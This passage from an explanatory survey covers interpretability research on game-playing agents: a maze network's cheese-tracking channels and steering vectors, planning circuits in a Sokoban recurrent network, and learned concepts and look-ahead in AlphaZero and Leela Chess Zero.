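They also asked 15 people to watch clips from each cluster and rate, from 1 to 5, whether the clips showed one consistent skill, whether they matched a written description, and whether the skills helped in understanding the agent's decisions. Average ratings across three games ranged from 4.10 to 4.50. Raters may agree that clips look alike because the game keeps producing similar scenes. In Ninja, every finished level ends with a wall on the right, so almost any sensible way of grouping the frames would put those endings together. Showing that the agent uses a cluster to choose an action would require changing the cluster number while leaving the picture alone, and seeing whether the action changes.

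## Maze and Sokoban agents explained one network at a time

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained agents on a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned the same reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues searched one of these networks for the two goals. Other researchers later explained much more of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, including the weights that build its plans.

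### A mouse with two goals

The maze network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, about ten times as many as the CoinRun network. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares in the corner. When the cheese lies elsewhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes and heads for the corner in others.

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the corner often coincide at first, and along that stretch researchers can't tell from the mouse's moves which one it is heading for. This is another example of policy-environment entanglement, but in a maze researchers can see exactly where it ends, at the "decision square" where the two routes split. Mini and colleagues marked this square and discarded mazes that had none.

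In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The last of these should not matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls, but Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close. The evidence for that is thin, because leaving this distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. They also fitted the model to 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes. Greater values of the first two distances predicted less cheese-seeking in all 13 networks, and greater values of the third did so in nine.

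### Channels that track the cheese

A convolutional layer outputs channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the image. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels whose strongest activations moved with it.

They tested the channels with activation patching. If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in a different place, the mouse should behave as if it had moved there. In 200 mazes, the patch changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese positions differed and 11% of the time when they matched. The channels therefore track the cheese,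 but they also carry something else that affects the mouse's choice.

A second measurement was less favourable. Across every free square in 30 mazes, patching from a maze with randomly placed cheese shifted the action probabilities by an average of 1.26%, and patching from a maze with cheese in the same position shifted them by 0.88%. So 70% of the change appeared even when the cheese position stayed the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the shifts were 0.54% with randomly placed cheese and 0.60% with cheese in the same position. Mini and colleagues concede that these results are somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

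### Redirecting the mouse

If the rest of the network uses a channel to locate the cheese, writing a false position into that channel should send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the 11 channels to a large positive value without changing the input image. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path to each target square and calculated

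$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the edited network makes the correct move at step $i$. The result is a typical probability per step, so it allows a fair comparison between long and short paths. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

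These numbers are probabilities per step, not success rates for whole paths. At 0.7 per step, the mouse has about a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong or wasted move, although it may still arrive after a detour. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found.

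They also steered the network without choosing any channels by hand. They ran it on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and called the difference between the activations the cheese vector. They then added a multiple of this vector at every later step:

$$A'(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + \alpha\,\big[A(m, c, x_0) - A(m, \varnothing, x_0)\big]$$

Here $A$ stands for the layer's activations, $m$ for the maze, $c$ for the position of the cheese, $x$ for the position of the mouse and $x_0$ for its starting square. $\varnothing$ means there is no cheese.

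Setting $\alpha$ to −1 subtracts the vector. At the starting square, two of the three terms cancel and leave exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the edit must hide the cheese there. The arithmetic does not guarantee this at other squares, but the edit usually kept working after the mouse had moved. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. This suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular location rather than controlling how strongly cheese attracts the mouse in general. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the network had already detected the cheese.

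A similar vector for the top-right corner showed the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Mini and colleagues had guessed that this vector represents the priority of reaching the corner, but a simple priority setting should have an effect both when added and when subtracted.

This work identifies some of the network's information about the cheese, but it doesn't describe how the network finds a path between the walls or selects one goal when the two conflict.

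### A puzzle that punishes haste

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers have long used the game to test planning programs, which search through possible sequences of moves before making one.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban without giving it a search procedure or a simulator of the game. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one move to the next. Its main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, while a rival network with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84%.

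Guez and colleagues argued that the DRC behaves like a planner because it copes with new layouts, learns from relatively little data and solves more levels when it has extra time at the start. They deliberately defined planning by behaviour, which left open what happened inside the network.

The network's layout makes that question easier to study. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, each a grid the size of the board. A researcher can therefore look up the activations for any square, though in some channels they are shifted by a square or two.

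### What extra thinking time changes

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC with 1.29 million parameters. Training took two billion steps on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. The agent solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. A convolutional network without memory solved 97.9% and 59.4%, although it had more than twice as many parameters.

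To give the agent thinking time, the team showed it the opening position several times and ignored the moves it chose. Six such steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the benefit began to shrink after 16. The extra time seems to help by preventing premature moves. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the others.

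The agent also sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for computation, even though each step carried a penalty of 0.1 points. The team counted 13,702 such cycles in the medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Aimless wandering would look the same, so the team ran two tests. In the first, forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. In the second, the team trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more the agents stood still instead of circling, while the total number of steps spent on the two together stayed roughly constant. Most of the cycles therefore appear to give the agent time to compute, though some may be accidental.

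### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the network holds a plan that a researcher can read. They trained a separate DRC for 250 million steps and gave each square two labels: the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each label could be up, down, left, right or never. Because the labels depend on later moves, the team let the agent finish each level before labelling the earlier positions.

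For each property, they trained a linear probe whose only input was the 32 activations for one square in one layer. A probe might succeed just because the answer can be read from the board, for instance where a narrow corridor lets a box go only one way. The team therefore trained comparison probes on the picture of the board, and these did much worse. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved with each tick, which fits the idea that the agent uses thinking time to work on a plan.

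Bush and colleagues next tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the first move at the start of the long route. If the activations only recorded a decision made elsewhere in the network, the agent should still have taken the short route. The table shows how often it solved the level by the long route instead, using vectors from trained probes or random vectors of similar size.

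| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors varied widely in their effects, but the trained probes clearly did better. The team designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make 200, so the levels were less varied than 200 separate designs would have been.

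In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on standard hard levels, trying to change one move at a time. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 86.4%. Editing the activations along the probe's directions produced the intended move 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction and excluded pushes that would obviously have trapped the box.

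The probe for the agent's own movement gave a very different result. Its F1 score was 72.3%, yet editing along its directions changed the move as intended only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% in the more generous count. Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent in more than 90% of their levels by editing much the same property. A later analysis found that the agent's planned movement affects its choice only when it is not pushing a box. The levels with a long and a short walk tested that situation, while the standard levels also included moves where the agent was pushing a box. Because each team designed its own test, the two could reach opposite impressions of nearly the same network.

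### Channels that store a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 network again and found that they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand and sorted them by what a strong activation at a square indicates.

| Group | Channels | Meaning of a strong activation at a square |
|---|---|---|
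| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in a particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in a particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Objects | 8 | A target, or in some channels a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern that the team could name |

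The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some are short-term channels, which store moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others are long-term channels, which store moves from about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and a short-term channel then stores it.

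This network's channels separate features unusually neatly. The 2024 paper also applied sparse autoencoders to it. Every interpretable feature in the autoencoders already had its own channel in the network, and single channels matched the true labels for the agent's next action better than the autoencoder features did.

The plan grows through convolutional kernels, which are small grids of weights that compute each square's new activation from the squares around it. Let $R_{x,y}$ be the activation for "push right" at column $x$ and row $y$, with rows numbered from the top, and let $D_{x,y}$ be the same for "push down". Without the network's gates and duplicate channels, the update looks roughly like this:

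$$R_{x,y} \leftarrow f\big(u_{x,y} + aR_{x-1,y} + bR_{x+1,y} + cD_{x,y-1} - dD_{x,y}\big)$$

The term $u$ comes from the picture of the board, $f$ keeps the result within bounds, and the other letters are positive weights. If a box will go right from the square on the left, it will arrive at this square and may continue, so $a$ extends a path forwards. If a box has to go right from the square on the right, it must first reach that square, perhaps from this one, so $b$ extends a path backwards. The weight $c$ lets a path turn a corner, but it is smaller than $a$ and $b$, which favours straight lines. The last term makes the two directions compete for the square.

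These weights encode where a box ends up after a push, which is a small part of the rules of Sokoban. The network learned this during training without being given the rule.

### One plan, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network through a position with one box and one target, where going down and then right was exactly as good as going right and then down.

1. On the first tick, the layers that read the picture activate path channels beside the box and beside the target. "Down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square.
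2. Over the next ticks, the kernels extend both routes forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and carry them around the corners.
3. Negative contributions at the target, and wherever there is an obstacle, stop the routes from running on.
4. During the agent's second step, the competition on the box's square ends. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, so "down" wins and the other route fades.
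5. The agent-movement channels copy the box's route with a shift of one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. They also work out how the agent can get there.
6. Four channels pick out the move planned for the agent's own square, and another four spread that move over the whole board. The final layers turn it into an action.
7. After the move, the new picture cancels the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

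The first four stages come from this particular position, and the last three describe how the network handles any plan. When the team set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero to check the fourth stage, both routes stayed active.

The same kernels let the network abandon a bad route. In one large level, the path that grew backwards from the target passed the correct turning and ran into a wall. Walls produce negative activations, and the kernels carried these back along the path until the route was weak enough for the network to switch to the correct turning. When the team forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this edit on 512 levels, when part of a plan was about to collapse beside a square with negative activations. The edit prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and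 48.9% for short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected, because negative activations in short-term channels also come from competition between directions.

### How much of the behaviour this explains

The team labelled 75 of the 96 channels, but a label doesn't guarantee a complete explanation, and no single number measures how much of the agent's behaviour the account covers. To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the team erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the previous picture. The path channels mattered far more than the others, though the others also contributed. Erasing all 59 path channels in this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels.

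The team also tried to change the agent's next move in 10,000 positions by rewriting channels according to their labels. Rewriting the box-movement and agent-movement channels together worked 88.1% of the time. Rewriting the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but those channels feed almost directly into the output, so this result provides little evidence about planning.

In a more demanding test, the team used its account of the network to fix a failure. On long, winding levels, the original agent could solve boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones. The team traced the failure to the path channels, where activations faded as a route grew because the agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After the team multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the agent solved such levels up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could make the plans chaotic.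 The team could not have identified which weights to change from a description of the agent's behaviour alone.

The team's explanation is strongest on how the network finds a route for one box. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, and the team hasn't explained how or when it switches. This is a serious omission, since the order in which a player moves the boxes often determines whether a Sokoban level can still be solved. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

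### Whether this counts as planning

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets the result guide its behaviour. The interventions give good evidence for the first and last of these, but the evidence for evaluation is weaker. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best, because they had found no sign of plans existing side by side. But a year later, when they examined the network's channels instead of using probes, they could see two routes at once and the competition between them.

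The network normally finds short routes in that competition because its kernels extend every route at a similar speed, so a short one usually connects first. It does not compare the routes by length. The team set up the network's memory with two half-finished routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7, and gave both the same distance left to cover. The agent took the longer one. When they gave the longer route a slightly larger gap to close, the shorter one won. The network does reject routes that run into walls, which is a fairly crude form of evaluation.

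The 2025 paper goes further and presents the network as the first clear example of an agent that is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the agent reasons internally to plan its routes. The case that it has a goal distinct from its training is weaker, because it rests on reading the path activations as a kind of value function, and the paper says that these activations don't reflect the penalty for each step.

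### What a second network confirmed

The Sokoban agent's small size clearly helped researchers explain it. A person can inspect its 96 channels by hand, but not the many thousands in a larger model. Researchers explained much less of the maze network, though it is less than three times as large, so size alone does not account for the difference. The DRC is also easier to interpret because its memory keeps the layout of the board from the first layer to the last, and because each move it plans corresponds to a location on the board.

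The complaint about bespoke environments applies more to the maze study than to the Sokoban studies. Mini and colleagues wrote their own software to edit mazes and to draw the mouse's preferences as arrows. Their idea of a decision square makes sense only in a maze without loops. They compared the behaviour of several networks, but the 11 channels come from one network. The later Sokoban teams used a large set of levels that Guez and colleagues had published. The table lists the networks in which these studies found each result.

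| Result | Networks |
|---|---|
| Cheese-tracking channels | One maze network |
| Probes can read planned box pushes | The DRC of Bush and colleagues; the DRC of Taufeeque and colleagues, a smaller DRC and a convolutional network without memory |
| Editing planned pushes redirects the agent | The main DRCs of both teams |
| Path channels and plan extension kernels | One DRC in detail, and four more with different random starting weights |
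| Competition between directions | The same DRC, and most of the other four |

Both teams found planned box pushes even though their networks received the board in different formats and trained for very different lengths of time. The results confirm each other, but not fully independently, because the teams shared an author and the 2024 probes borrowed from Bush and colleagues' design. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without memory and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

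The evidence for the detailed mechanism is narrower. For the four extra networks, the team did not inspect channels by hand but labeled them automatically by how well each predicted later moves. This method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each network. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%, so the match between networks is approximate. All five networks share an architecture, a puzzle and a training method. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer, or even a different convolutional network, might solve Sokoban in another way.

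Language-model research began with small networks too. Taufeeque and colleagues list early studies of modular addition and of small language transformers, including the work on induction heads, followed by studies of GPT-2 small, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They argue that the algorithm they describe is more complicated than those in most of these studies. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku may contain more detail in total, they say, but it consists of many separate explanations, each valid only for its own prompt, whereas an explanation based on weights applies to every input. They are judging their own work, and they also list behaviour they cannot explain, so their account does not fully cover every input. Still, the comparison suggests that training with reward does not make a network especially hard to explain, since by this measure one of the most thorough accounts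 of any network is of a reward-trained agent.

Discoveries are easier to follow up in language models than in game-playing agents. Somebody who finds an induction head in a small language model can look for one in a larger model, because both are transformers that predict text and can process the same test sentence. Researchers can't follow up a path channel in the same way, because the concept depends on a memory shaped like a board. There is also little reason to train an agent a thousand times larger when the existing one already solves 99% of ordinary levels.

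Methods have been easier to reuse than findings. The cheese vector study and a study on steering language models, both published in 2023, share three authors and use nearly the same arithmetic. But the cheese vector itself is of no use outside the maze game.

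## Chess networks and the value of a shared vocabulary

Unlike Sokoban, chess gives researchers a reason to train large networks, because players prepare for games with the strongest programs available. The two most closely studied chess networks have about 18 and 85 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network, and several teams have worked on them. If a lack of words is the main obstacle to interpreting agents, chess networks should be an easy case, because chess has a rich vocabulary that includes forks, pins and passed pawns.

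### Learning from search

DeepMind's program AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore mostly the promising continuations. AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns by playing against itself, without using any human games.

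The only reward is the result of the game, and it affects the move probabilities indirectly. After each search, the program records the share of simulations that began with each move $a$. If this share is $\pi(a)$ and the network's own probability is $p(a)$, training minimises

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

along with an error term for the value. Suppose the search runs 800 simulations and spends 600 on one move, 160 on another and 40 on a third. The network then learns to output probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. It receives a complete answer for every position, much as a language model in pretraining receives the next word. A policy-gradient agent, which adjusts its policy directly from reward, never receives such an answer.

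AlphaZero's training data still shift as it learns, because they come from its own games. The data do not shift for the other network, which belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that this network learned by supervised learning from searches that an earlier model had carried out. Neither network can therefore show what learning from reward alone does to interpretability, and Leela's is especially far from a policy-gradient agent. They are more useful for testing whether size and vocabulary matter.

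### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The network's main body is a stack of 20 convolutional layers, whose published sizes imply about 23 million parameters.

Probes need labels, and chess programmers had already written code that produces them. Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, evaluates a position with hand-written formulas that score features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety and threats. The team used these scores as concepts and programmed 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer and at many stages of the network's training. Because a layer has 16,384 activations, they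 penalised probes for using many of them.

For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true score in position $m$, $g_m$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar{c}$ is the average score. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 after ten layers. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's activations than from the raw board, so the network had computed something relevant to them. One probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. The team took this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, remained hard or impossible to read. The penalty may be partly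 to blame, since there are more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe may need many activations to keep track of them.

Many concepts began to be readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The team also fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's value output from a few human concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights for the pieces were close to the values that beginners learn. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network went from treating most opening moves alike to strongly preferring the standard ones.

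Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, looked at games between versions of the network from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He thought the network had only a crude understanding of material at 16,000 steps, and that it improved mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. His judgement broadly matches the results from the formula, which is reassuring because the two methods have little in common.

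The team tested every stage of training on the same positions from human games, which was easy because chess has a large archive. If they had tested each stage on its own games, non-stationary data could have spoiled the comparison, because the positions would have changed along with the network. They also repeated the training, and the concepts developed in a very similar way, though the finished networks still differed in some of their choices. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, the networks from two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to one standard reply, while the other two strongly preferred another.

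### What the probes cannot show

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have found something that usually accompanies the concept, as the end of the level accompanied the coin in CoinRun. Researchers could separate those two by moving the coin, but the rules of chess sometimes prevent this. For example, if a queen shields its own king from an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so an experimenter can't change "the queen can be captured" without changing anything else.

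The Stockfish probe's errors show how a label can be nearly right. The team examined the positions where the probe was most wrong. In 12 of them its estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this threat because its search follows a sequence of captures to the end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the sequence, so its network has to account for the threat. The probe had therefore picked up an evaluation similar to Stockfish's, but with more look-ahead.

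Later work provided some of the missing causal evidence. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found directions in AlphaZero's activations for known strategic themes, then steered the network along them. Steering improved the network's performance on puzzles about the same theme, most for the directions that had best distinguished positions with the theme from positions without it. At least some of the concepts researchers can read from the network therefore also affect its moves.

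Probes can also find only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. To look for other features, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, as the CoinRun team had done, and extracted 36 patterns from each layer. Some were easy to recognise when drawn on a board. One showed the squares that a player could reach by moving diagonally, and another showed how many enemy pieces could move to each square. But the team could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, even though it included a former world chess champion.

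### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela's network only recognises good moves or also looks ahead to future moves. They studied the network without its search, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a word, so the team could use methods developed for language models and look up activations by square.

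They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best continuation. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because such positions may not require looking ahead. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Many of these begin with a sacrifice. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold important information about h4 before any piece has moved.

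The team tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed the main network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that the difference would involve something the weaker network had missed. They then ran the main network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

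The square where the player's follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They also found that this information reaches the first move partly through one attention head in layer 12, which often carries it from the follow-up's destination square to the first move's destination square. A single weight controls how much information flows between those two squares. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

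Another experiment suggests that h4 probably matters because a rook will arrive there, and not because of what is already happening on the square. In 78 of the network's 360 attention heads, the attention pattern resembles the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. The team blocked information from leaving the follow-up's destination, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. In 60% of puzzles the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The piece has not yet reached the square, so it is hard to see why its type should matter unless the network is computing what the piece will do from there.

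Finally, the team trained a probe to predict where the follow-up move would land, given the destination of the first move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The 92% comes from puzzles that have one best continuation and that the network solves, so accuracy on ordinary positions would probably be lower.

These experiments show that the network uses information about a future move, but they don't reveal the algorithm behind this. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several continuations. They were also unsure why patching the destination of the opponent's reply had little effect, even though the reply determines whether the follow-up is possible. One of their guesses is that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

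### Longer lines and overridden look-ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Patching the destination of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Evidence for the seventh is weaker, because a probe for its destination had low accuracy, though better than on a random network. Cruz suggests that seven moves may be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

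Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square, and the original result looks less general when the puzzles are split this way. The attention head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands on a different square. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues had mostly studied puzzles where this head matters, because their filter favoured sacrifices. They had noticed that their results were weaker in the other puzzles.

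Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative continuations. Disrupting the squares involved in one continuation often made the network switch to the other. This suggests that the network processes more than one possibility, which is closer to search than anything in the 2024 results.

A network that has a look-ahead mechanism doesn't always follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, where the correct move keeps only a residual probability. It concludes that look-ahead works normally in these positions but is overridden by learned priors. A researcher who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determined the move would wrongly predict what the network plays in them.

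### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search favoured and several that it rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and searched for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that satisfied

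$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the favoured continuation and $z_t^{-}$ those along a rejected one. In words, the favoured line should always contain at least as much of the concept. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as a threat against its own pieces, they reversed the inequality. They also required $v$ to use few activations.

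Many of the resulting directions were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The team trained this student on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's move in new examples. It improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested for novelty by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

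Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and attempted a new set on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
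| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn attack, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour left a weakness near the enemy king that mattered several moves later. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards. Studying the lines did not seem to teach another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle on this concept but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one.

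All four players improved, but the numbers are small, with 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. The team had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions, although it had made that comparison for the student network. The players may therefore have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its tendency to give up material for active pieces, which would have helped with almost any of the puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that strong players can learn from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the team had extracted.

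The team never had to put the new concepts into words, because they taught them through examples and relied on the grandmasters to see what the examples had in common. They also measured how each new concept related to familiar ones, which helps to characterize a concept without defining it. For instance, they found that the concept behind the bishop's detour was linked to gaining space.

### What a vocabulary provides

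Researchers usually name a feature in a language model by reading the passages on which it is most active. If those passages are all about contract law, the feature probably has something to do with it. Anyone who can read can make a first guess and write new passages to test it. Chess has reasonable substitutes for readable text. Stockfish's formulas can label any number of positions, Lichess supplies puzzles with their solutions, and a strong player can look at a dozen boards and say what they share.

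Most games and control tasks have few of these resources. A simulator can label the network's inputs, such as the angle of every joint, but not the judgements between input and action, which in chess have names like "king safety". Nobody has written hundreds of formulas for how well a robot arm is placed to pick up a cup, and there is no archive of expert attempts with written commentary. People are good at picking up cups, but much of that skill is hard to put into words.

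The missing vocabulary is therefore a handicap, and it may help to explain why most of the examples in *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* are relatives of AlphaZero. But it is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the best causal evidence about a chess network came from work that hardly used the vocabulary. To label "the square where the follow-up move lands", Jenner and colleagues needed the rules of chess and a list of solutions, but no theory of good play. The Sokoban researchers similarly labelled squares by the agent's later moves, and they explained their network in far more detail, even though Sokoban has no comparable body of theory. McGrath and colleagues, who relied most on human concepts, learned a great deal about what the network represents but little about how it computes a move.

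The comparison with Sokoban is not entirely fair, because Leela's network is much larger and chess is a harder game. The network's size may prevent a fuller explanation, even with a good vocabulary.

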